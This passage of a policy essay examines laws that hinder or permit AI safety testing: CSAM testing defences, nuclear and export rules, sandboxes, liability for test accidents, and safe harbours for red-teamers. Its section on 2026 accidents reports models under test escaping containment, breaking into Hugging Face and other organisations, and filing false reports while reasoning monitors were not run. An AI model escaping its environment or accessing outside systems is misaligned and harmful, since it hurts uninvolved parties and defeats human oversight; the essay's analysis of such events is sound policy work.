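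The defence can cover a fairly long list of offences concerning obscene and abusive material. Some involve text, such as possessing a manual on abusing children, so the scheme could apply to tests of chatbots as well as image generators. It could not cover tests involving weapons secrets or unauthorised access to computers. The Secretary of State may change the list by regulations, with Parliament's approval.

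The defence will matter more once section 72 of the Act takes effect, which had not happened by August 2026. Section 72 will make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply something for use in creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's factsheet on the new offences, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), states that section 72 will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. Even so, a tester might worry about the word "adapt". Measuring a model's full ability can mean removing its refusals or training it further, and a team that does this to see whether the model will produce abuse images has arguably adapted it for that use. The government seems to have anticipated this, because the testing defence can cover the section 72 offence.

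The scheme does not require anyone to test. One reaction quoted in Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* called for a "mandatory duty" on developers to use it. Without such a duty, a developer that would rather not know about its model's faults can ignore the scheme, though it may face some indirect pressure. Once lawful testing is available, a company that skipped it can no longer defend itself against a claim by arguing that the criminal law prevented it from testing, so a court may be more willing to find that it should have known about the fault.

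The authorisation would also have no effect on American criminal law. That is a serious limitation, since many of the leading developers are American.

### The American position

In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that involved no real child. Congress then passed a narrower law, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers such images if they are legally obscene, as Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has made the most sustained case for a testing exemption. Her paper *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) examines the constitutional limits on prosecuting people for these images. In her summary of that work, *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, she concludes that the constitution protects some of the images as free speech but not others, including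 faked pornographic images of real teenage girls.

A tester can't safely rely on the protected category, because nobody can be sure before running a prompt whether the output will resemble a real child, perhaps one in the training data, or whether a jury would find it obscene. Federal law gives a defence to a person who possesses fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys or reports them. But the defence doesn't cover producing images, and a serious test could exceed the limit within an hour.

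Mithani reports that companies and researchers who test for this ability have no federal protection. Some states, including Arkansas, have written an exception for adversarial testing into their laws, but a tester in Arkansas can still face federal charges.

Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal safe harbour, which she and her Stanford colleagues recommended in July 2025. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it did for good-faith security research in 2022. But a later administration could withdraw the letter, and it would not bind state prosecutors. An executive order would be just as easy to reverse. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for many of them.

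The main objection to a safe harbour is that offenders could pose as testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would make abuse harder but exclude independent researchers whom the company has not invited, who may be the most willing to publish an embarrassing result. The British scheme could in principle admit them because the government vets each tester, but vetting takes time.

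There is some direct evidence that the law is preventing tests. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his organisation would do more red teaming and research on specific models, but holds back because it cannot tell which parts are legally risky. Thorn also relies on partners authorised to store and review abuse material, so when one of its own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for those partners to report back. Rust-Smith's account is stronger evidence than anything in the previous section on AI testing and legal fear, because he is responsible for the work and names the law as the reason for not doing it. However, it comes from a single organisation, which favours more testing.

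There is less evidence about large developers, few of which discuss this kind of testing in public. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material, and Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that committed in 2024 to Thorn's design principles, which include red teaming. Some testing evidently happens under the present law, but outsiders cannot tell how much companies have limited it on legal advice.

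Pfefferkorn renewed her proposal in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. In an opinion article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that companies are afraid to test rigorously because the law does not protect well-meaning testers. Newser reports that she called for immediate congressional hearings. But Grok is a rather weak example for her argument. xAI could have lawfully tested whether Grok would undress people in photographs by using pictures of consenting adult staff, so if it did not, fear of prosecution is an unlikely reason.

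The federal bills closest to the subject would not solve the problem. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect cloud companies that store abuse material for law enforcement, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). It passed the Senate on 20 May 2026 and reached the House the next day, as Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) shows. A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim is about removing abuse material from training data, as Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reports. H.R. 1283 would prohibit child pornography made with AI and had not advanced past introduction by June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Such a prohibition would add to testers' risk unless it made an exception for them.

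Politics may explain part of the delay. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see making red teaming safer as a favour to large technology companies, which they think deserve punishment. The Safe Cloud Storage Act suggests that senators will accept an exemption closely tied to police work. A testing exemption would mostly benefit companies, so its supporters may have to show that it would benefit children too.

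### Nuclear secrets and export controls

Tests involving weapons face different prohibitions. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" even if a private person worked it out without using government documents. A tester who passed on an accurate weapon design produced by a model might therefore commit an offence. A tester without security clearance would also have trouble telling whether the design was accurate. Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, whose staff can lawfully make that judgement.

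Export controls restrict who may see a test result. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same Californian laboratory. A developer may need a licence before a foreign member of its red team can read a detailed answer about weapons production, or before sending that answer to the UK's AI Security Institute. The rules mostly exempt information that is already public, so many tests built from published science avoid the problem, but it is greatest for the most realistic tests.

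A public exemption like the British one would be a poor solution here, because the information itself is dangerous in a way that one more abusive image in a secure laboratory is not. A government would do better to run these tests with cleared staff or to license particular teams. Either way, the amount of testing depends on how many staff and how much computing power the government provides.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

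A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme that lets a firm try something for a limited time with some rules relaxed or penalties suspended. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI, alone or jointly with other states, and sets out how they work.

A company applies to the national authority, which has three months to decide. The authority and the company then agree on a plan that sets the trial's aims, methods, conditions and length. The company's later protection depends on following this plan.

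During the trial, the authority advises the company on how to meet the Act's requirements and helps it identify risks. If the work reveals a significant danger to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must reduce it. The authority can suspend the trial if the company can't.

Under Article 57(12), a company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act. If authorities responsible for other laws took part in the supervision and gave guidance, the company is also protected from fines under those laws. It remains liable for any damage the experiment does to third parties. Because victims lose nothing, this relief is much easier to defend than a liability shield. It does not cover criminal prosecution, so an Article 57 sandbox could not authorise the tests for abuse material described above.

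At the end, the company can ask for written proof of what it did, and the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. The company can use both to show that its product complies with the Act. Regulators must consider them favourably, which may speed up approval.

### Whether sandboxes are any use for frontier models

Article 57 sandboxes offer little to a developer that wants to test a frontier model before release. Article 2(8) already excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer that tests for dangerous capabilities on a simulated network before release therefore risks no fine under the Act for the test itself.

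The sandboxes are also designed for AI systems, such as a tool for sorting job applications, rather than for general-purpose models. National authorities run them, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has most of the relevant expertise. In November 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing this gap through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026. The proposal would let the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which could include a frontier developer's chatbot or agent. The Omnibus also gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to open their national sandboxes, according to the Council of the EU's summary of the agreement reached in May.

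Even an EU-level sandbox might attract the wrong companies, because a regulator would see the test results as they arrive. A developer that expects good results has little to lose by entering and may get faster approval. One that suspects a serious problem can test in private, where the Act's exemption for pre-release work already protects it, and decide afterwards what to do.

The American proposal is more openly about getting products to market. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that hindered its AI product. Its application would describe the expected benefits, the risks and how the company would reduce them. The agencies responsible for the rules would review the request, and missing the deadline would count as agreeing. A waiver would last two years,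 and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

Waiving federal regulations would help a company whose medical device or delivery drone does not fit an old rule. A frontier developer running safety tests faces few federal regulations that could be waived, since its main duties come from state law, its own published framework and a voluntary accord. Criminal statutes obstruct tests for abuse material, and an agency cannot waive a statute just because it administers rules in the same field.

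In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which companies would try AI products in real conditions while the government temporarily switched off or adjusted particular regulations. The trials would start in sectors such as healthcare, transport and professional services. Companies would need a licence, and the government could stop a trial and fine the company if it broke the licence's terms. These precautions are sensible, but they concern the risks of using a product in a hospital or on a road. The proposal gives frontier developers no particular reason to look for dangerous capabilities.

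The three schemes all assume that regulation is keeping a useful product off the market. The law does not forbid most dangerous-capability tests, but developers hesitate to run them because of what the results might show. A sandbox for that problem would have to protect those results or reduce the penalty for reporting them. Article 57 partly does this by suspending fines, but only for products where the developer has already agreed to let the authority take part.

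### Evidence from banks and carmakers

Finance has the longest record with sandboxes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016 and received 146 applications in the first year. It accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test their products.

In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues compared the capital firms raised before and after entering a sandbox with the capital raised by firms that did not enter. Entry was associated with an increase of about 15% in capital raised and about 50% in the probability of raising any.

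The regulator chose promising firms that investors might have backed anyway, so Cornelli and colleagues also compared firms in early groups with firms admitted later, which had passed the same selection. They also compared early firms with similar firms that never entered. The effect persisted in both comparisons. Firms that entered early may still have been closer to launching a product, but these results make selection a less likely explanation for the whole increase.

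The findings suggest that investors value a regulator's attention, either because they learn something about the firm from it or because it reduces uncertainty about the rules. They don't show that the sandbox made financial products safer. To test that, researchers would need to compare later complaints, losses or enforcement cases, or count the faults that firms found and repaired during their trials. A sandbox could help its members raise more capital without affecting safety, or could even reduce safety if investors mistook admission for official approval.

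American bank regulators have used a more relevant kind of permission. In December 2018 five federal agencies issued a joint statement on new methods of detecting money laundering, including AI. A bank that tried one risked producing evidence that its existing controls were inadequate, because the new system might find suspicious payments that the old one had missed.

The agencies promised that a pilot exposing gaps in a bank's controls would "not necessarily result in supervisory action". They also said they would assess the bank's existing system separately from the pilot's results, and would not automatically treat it as deficient because the new system found more. The agencies remain free to act, and banks' legal obligations are unchanged, but this removes one way a bank could be punished for adopting a better test.

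Frontier developers face the same difficulty when testing methods improve. Suppose a developer uses a better way to draw out a model's abilities on a model it released six months earlier, and discovers that the model was already above a threshold at release. A regulator could take this as proof that the original test was careless. Under a promise like the one from 2018, the regulator would judge the first test by the methods available at the time, but would still require the developer to deal with the danger it now knows about. Such a promise would have little downside. Its effect is hard to predict, though, because banks had other reasons to try new systems after 2018, including better technology and the high cost of the old ones.

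American law normally bars a company from putting a vehicle on the road unless it meets federal safety standards. In 2015 Congress exempted vehicles that a manufacturer uses only for testing or evaluation, if it agrees not to sell them afterwards. The exemption does not excuse the manufacturer from state traffic law or from paying for injuries.

The ban on selling the test vehicle separates this exemption from a typical sandbox, where the trial is a step towards selling the same product. A similar condition could work for AI. The law might allow a developer to build a version of a model without safeguards, or one trained to be dangerous, on condition that it never releases that version and destroys it after the test. This condition would be harder to enforce than the one for cars, because a company can copy a model's weights in minutes without anything going missing.

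Congress limited the 2015 exemption to manufacturers that had already sold compliant vehicles in the United States. This excluded companies with no safety record, but also new firms developing self-driving cars. Those firms had to use vehicles that met the standards or apply for a separate exemption.

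## Who pays when a test causes harm

Testers who are allowed to run a risky test usually remain responsible for injuries it causes, as they do under the carmakers' exemption and the EU's sandboxes. Who pays became an urgent question for frontier AI in the summer of 2026, when models being tested broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the testing.

### The accidents of 2026

The best-documented accident began while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its released products have. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and looked there for answers to the test. In July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Xinhua's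 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents (models acting through software tools) took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says a security alert on 19 July led its staff to connect the intrusion to OpenAI the next day, and it disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

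OpenAI concedes that one of its teams had noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May. The company also had software that monitors models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, and it has started to isolate its test environments more strictly. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

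The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident separately. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June.

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A month later it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. More cases emerged in the autumn. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. In October Anthropic revealed that one of its models had sent a false homicide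 report to the Philadelphia police in July, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. The higher figure comes from the company's own reports of lost control, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions against reading it as a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

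### Regulators and lawsuits

The Trump administration holds that the developer is responsible under existing law. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the president's task force on AI, which is considering mandatory incident reports. He said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He had told Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected and to patch their systems. Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that people at the labs must accept responsibility.

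The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, began looking into AI companies before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, on 14 October, and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. By early November, it had not announced formal action against either company. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test end up hacking someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

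Infobae lists METR among the organisations covered by the FTC's inquiry but does not say whether the agency suspects METR of wrongdoing or only wants its records. Either could make an outside evaluator more reluctant to investigate future accidents.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gets into a computer or causes someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST still has to prove its claim. OpenAI maintains that no human directed the attack, so the dispute may depend on how much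 its staff knew from the warnings in May and June.

LASST must also show that it was itself harmed. It claims the incident forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance of success. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

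California filed its own suit on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it ran its tests. This claim depends partly on what the company had promised, so it gives developers another reason to promise little. California also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a large number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, and a court deciding the nuisance claim would have to consider how valuable the tests were.

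The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations differently. An order to change its testing or give up profits would affect OpenAI far more. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*.

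Other plaintiffs want courts to restrict development itself. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. CBS News reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* that a coalition of nonprofits is trying to block new models at five developers, including Google and Meta. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for details of their incidents. It may open formal investigations, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Türkiye Gazetesi's *OpenAI ve Anthropic'e soruşturma! 700'den fazla ajan kontrolden çıktı*.

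These cases might change how developers test, but their main aim is not to compensate the organisations that the models attacked. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to develop defences. According to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the wish nor the resources for a long court fight with a leading developer. The same article says there was no known criminal investigation of OpenAI at that point. A smaller victim would have even less bargaining power.

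### The case for tolerating accidents

Punishing accidents could discourage the most informative tests. A test for hacking ability reveals most when the model has few safeguards, but the model is also most likely to do damage then. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software from its released chatbot could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the test infrastructure. A developer worried about paying for accidents might test only the safeguarded version and learn much less.

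Monitoring does not involve the same trade-off, because staff can watch a test and stop it without weakening the model. OpenAI already monitored many other training runs. The Hugging Face incident is therefore poor evidence that hard tests require the public to tolerate break-ins.

The victims also never agreed to take part. Participants in an experiment can weigh its risks and refuse, but Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running the test, and only OpenAI could contain it. If the law excuses the accident, whoever happens to be harmed pays for part of the developer's research. That research may benefit everyone, which is a reason to share its cost widely.

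Accidents can also reduce testing even when no court is involved. Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations, and OpenAI delayed research while it repaired its systems. Better containment might have allowed both to keep testing.

### Negligence or strict liability

The liability rule affects how carefully developers test and how many tests they run. Suppose an escaped model does $50 million of harm to outsiders. With basic isolation, one test in 100 leads to an escape. Better isolation and constant monitoring would cost $200,000 per test and reduce the chance to one in 1,000. The table assumes that victims can always prove their case and that courts correctly recognise careful testing.

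| Legal rule | Containment the developer chooses | Developer's expected cost per test | Expected harm to outsiders per test | Who bears that harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Basic | $0 | $500,000 | Victims |
| Negligence | Better | $200,000 | $50,000 | Victims |
| Strict liability | Better | $250,000 | $50,000 | Developer |

Negligence and strict liability lead to the same containment here, because spending $200,000 avoids a larger expected payment under both. But developers run fewer tests under strict liability. For example, a test worth $220,000 to the developer goes ahead under negligence but not under strict liability. If nobody else benefits from the test, strict liability gives the better result, because the test costs society $250,000.

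Safety tests often benefit other people, though. If this one is worth $1 million to the public, society loses out when strict liability stops it. A government could prevent this by contributing $30,000, which seems fairer than leaving unsuspecting outsiders with $50,000 of expected harm.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court might overlook. Suppose the developer could spend $20,000 checking the test environment for holes, which would halve the remaining risk and prevent $25,000 of expected harm. A developer that pays for every accident will run the check. Under negligence, a developer has a financial reason to run it only if it thinks a court would notice the omission.

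In this example, strict liability adds only $50,000 to the cost of a well-contained test. It would add much more if an escape could cause billions of dollars of damage, so the fear that strict liability would prevent useful tests is more reasonable for the most dangerous tests.

American courts already apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They generally ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it poses a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Intrusion tests on frontier models are uncommon, but OpenAI's own findings suggest that reasonable care would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and copied data may not count as physical harm. A victim would therefore probably have to prove negligence unless a legislature changed the rule.

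Neither rule helps a victim that cannot collect compensation from the attacker or cannot identify it, as Hugging Face at first could not. In two older fields, space launch and medicine, governments have arranged money in advance in case a tester cannot pay.

### Rockets

A company that launches a commercial rocket from the United States needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA requires the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to be no more than 0.0001 per launch.

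The FAA then calculates the launch's maximum probable loss, the largest loss it can reasonably expect. For harm to outsiders, it disregards losses with less than a one in ten million chance. The company must buy insurance up to the calculated amount or show that it could pay. The law caps this requirement at $500 million for outsiders' claims, or at a lower amount if insurers will not sell that much cover at a reasonable price.

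The federal government may pay claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 money, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress must first approve the payment, and the cover does not apply if the company's wilful misconduct caused the loss. The company is again responsible for anything above the government's limit.

Suppose the FAA sets the maximum probable loss at $200 million and a rocket does $6 billion of damage. The insurer pays $200 million, the government can pay about $4 billion, and the company owes the remaining amount, about $1.8 billion. The companies involved in the launch must waive most claims against each other, since they chose to take part, but people on the ground keep all their claims.

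The government's cover creates some moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the harm. The licence's safety conditions have to counteract this. The cover is also largely untested, because the government paid nothing under it in its first three decades.

Congress gave companies less protection for some test flights. A company can get an experimental permit to fly a reusable rocket below orbit for research, to show that it meets the licensing rules, or to train a crew. The FAA must decide within 120 days, compared with 180 for a licence. The company still needs insurance, but the government does not cover losses above the insured amount, and the company cannot carry passengers or cargo for payment. Tests can still qualify for government cover if they are flown under a full licence, as SpaceX has done with its large Starship rocket.

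An AI version of the experimental permit would let a developer test sooner while ensuring that outsiders could collect compensation if the test harmed them. The required amount of coverage would be hard to set, because engineers can predict where a rocket's debris will fall much better than anyone can predict how far an escaped AI model will get or what it will do. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits suing the five developers cite an Anthropic securities filing, which warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance for a break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face seems more realistic, especially if developers gave insurers their records of earlier incidents in which they lost control of a model.

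### Drug trials

Clinical trials also combine prior approval with compensation, though compensation varies greatly between countries. Before a company gives people an experimental drug, it generally needs approval from an ethics committee and clearance from a regulator. Volunteers must then be told the risks and agree to take part, and they can withdraw at any time.

American federal rules do not require drug companies to compensate volunteers injured in their trials. For trials involving more than minimal risk, the consent form must state whether compensation or treatment is available, and volunteers cannot be asked to give up the right to sue for negligence. EU law requires every member state to have a compensation system, such as insurance or a guarantee. Germany requires insurance that pays even when nobody is legally at fault and provides at least €500,000 for a death or permanent inability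 to work. In the UK, drug companies usually promise to compensate volunteers in their trials without proof of negligence, while volunteers in trials run by the National Health Service often have to prove negligence.

In 2006, six healthy men in a London trial became critically ill within hours of receiving a new antibody called TGN1412. The UK regulator found no error in how the researchers had made or given the drug, and concluded that an unpredicted reaction was the most likely cause. A negligence claim would have been difficult to win because the men would have had to prove fault. TeGenero, the German company behind the drug, reportedly had £2 million of insurance for the trial and became insolvent within months, so the promised compensation depended on the money already set aside for it.

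India's experience partly supports the fear that compensation rules can discourage testing. In 2013 it made companies pay for injuries in clinical trials, and the rules also listed a drug's failure to work and the use of a placebo as possible grounds for payment. The US National Institutes of Health halted dozens of trials there, and new trials fell sharply. But approvals were already falling, and India's Supreme Court had forced the government to tighten its procedures, so the compensation rules were not the only cause. India narrowed the rules the following year. For AI tests, the equivalent rule would compensate outsiders for damage a model caused, without also making the developer pay for what it discovered about the model.

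### Combining a licence with guaranteed compensation

Rocket licences and the stricter clinical-trial systems require permission before a test and compensation for people it injures. The permission matters more for AI because a test could harm any organisation on the internet, and nobody can ask them all whether they accept the risk. A public body would have to judge the risk on their behalf.

The licence could cover only tests in which a highly capable model runs with reduced safeguards and an escape could reach outside systems. It could require constant monitoring, a named person with authority to stop the test, and prompt notice to anyone the model affects. The developer would also need insurance or a dedicated fund that pays outsiders for harm without making them prove negligence. In return, the government could agree not to fine the developer for an accident if the developer had followed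 the conditions.

This would separate punishment from compensation, which people debating tolerance tend to conflate. A careful developer could avoid being treated as a wrongdoer after an accident, and a company in Hugging Face's position could recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage without suing.

The main drawback is that licensing each test would be far too slow, because developers test models repeatedly during training. A regulator could instead approve a test facility and its procedures for a year, and require separate approval for unusually dangerous experiments. Even then, a developer could avoid the licence by testing a model with its safeguards on, so the state might have to pay for or require tests with them off.

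## Protecting outside researchers who test models

University groups, nonprofits and hobbyists can sometimes run tests on a released model that its developer skipped, and they may look for faults the developer would rather not find. Their reports can lead to repairs, but most of these testers need an account with the company whose model they are testing.

### Contracts, accounts and lawsuits

Anyone who uses a commercial AI model agrees to a usage policy. These policies typically prohibit requests for things like weapons instructions, as well as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A researcher who tries fifty jailbreaks to find out which work therefore breaks the contract each time, even if she reports every success to the company.

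The usual penalty is losing the account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed seven developers and found an appeals process at only three. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist investigating how closely its images copied existing work. A suspension may also stop a researcher's unrelated projects, and she will struggle to open another account if the company has blocked her credit card and email address.

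A lawsuit is less likely but could cost far more. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Neither law fits jailbreaking well. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a person who is allowed to use a computer does not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who types forbidden requests into her own account therefore has a good defence, but she might have to pay a lawyer to make it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

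It is hard to tell how much testing these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues rely on informal discussions with other researchers, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who were too worried to start. They say researchers have an incentive to study milder attacks instead of dangerous ones, and tend to show sensitive findings only to close contacts. They also observe that most outside research concentrates on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. Researchers may have chosen these models to avoid being suspended, but they also had other reasons to choose them, since Llama gives them deeper access and ChatGPT has an enormous number of users.

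### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which the company would not sue anyone who does good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

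The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, give researchers a transparent way to appeal, and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to:

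- test only the systems that the company's rules cover;
- report what they find promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users;
- stop if they come across other people's data, report it, and delete their copies.

When Longpre and colleagues published their paper, both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher most needs protection when her findings embarrass the company, which is also when the company has the strongest motive to find fault with her conduct. Longpre and colleagues therefore want a standard, based on what she did, that she could rely on in court. This would make the company's promise of protection more valuable without obliging it to tolerate misconduct.

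Two proposals would reduce a company's control over which researchers have accounts. A university or nonprofit could vet researchers in advance, give them access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. Alternatively, researchers could appeal after a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer. Vetting in advance is more dependable for researchers, but a company could undermine it by accepting only a few friendly institutions.

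The promise not to suspend researchers' accounts probably matters more than the promise not to sue, because most of the retaliation that Longpre and colleagues report from AI companies consists of suspensions. A promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher who can no longer use the model. Neither promise gives researchers immunity from criminal law, so they still could not lawfully test whether an image generator will produce child abuse material.

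More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but the limits of the new wording were unclear. None of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. Several had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, so a general pledge was evidently not enough.

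### Getting a report to the people who can fix the fault

Protecting researchers does not ensure that the flaws they find get fixed. Many researchers never report the flaws they discover, or tell only one developer when others have the same problem, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary of policy recommendations on AI flaws.

Longpre returned to this problem with a larger group in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The paper makes three proposals, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). Researchers would use a standard report form, so that a developer could reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. Developers would adopt the legal and technical safe harbours. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every affected company and keep a public record of how each one responded.

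The last proposal, a shared centre for reporting flaws, addresses a problem that safe harbours cannot solve. Models with similar training data or designs often share flaws, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on its competitors' too. If a researcher tells only the first company, the others remain exposed. The centre could warn them all at once, and its public record would give slow companies a reason to act.

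*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced in July FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting flaws in AI that can send a single report to several recipients. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports at launch, so the system's value depends on whether the large developers join.

### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne runs programmes through which companies receive, and often pay for, reports of security flaws. In January 2026, it introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The promise closely resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

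An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue good-faith researchers or report them to the authorities, even if they bypass technical protections. It also exempts them from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis" and promises to confirm their good faith if someone else sues them. Researchers must design their work to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve safety or security. They may lose the protection if they demand payment before revealing a flaw, take sensitive data, or copy the model to build a competing product.

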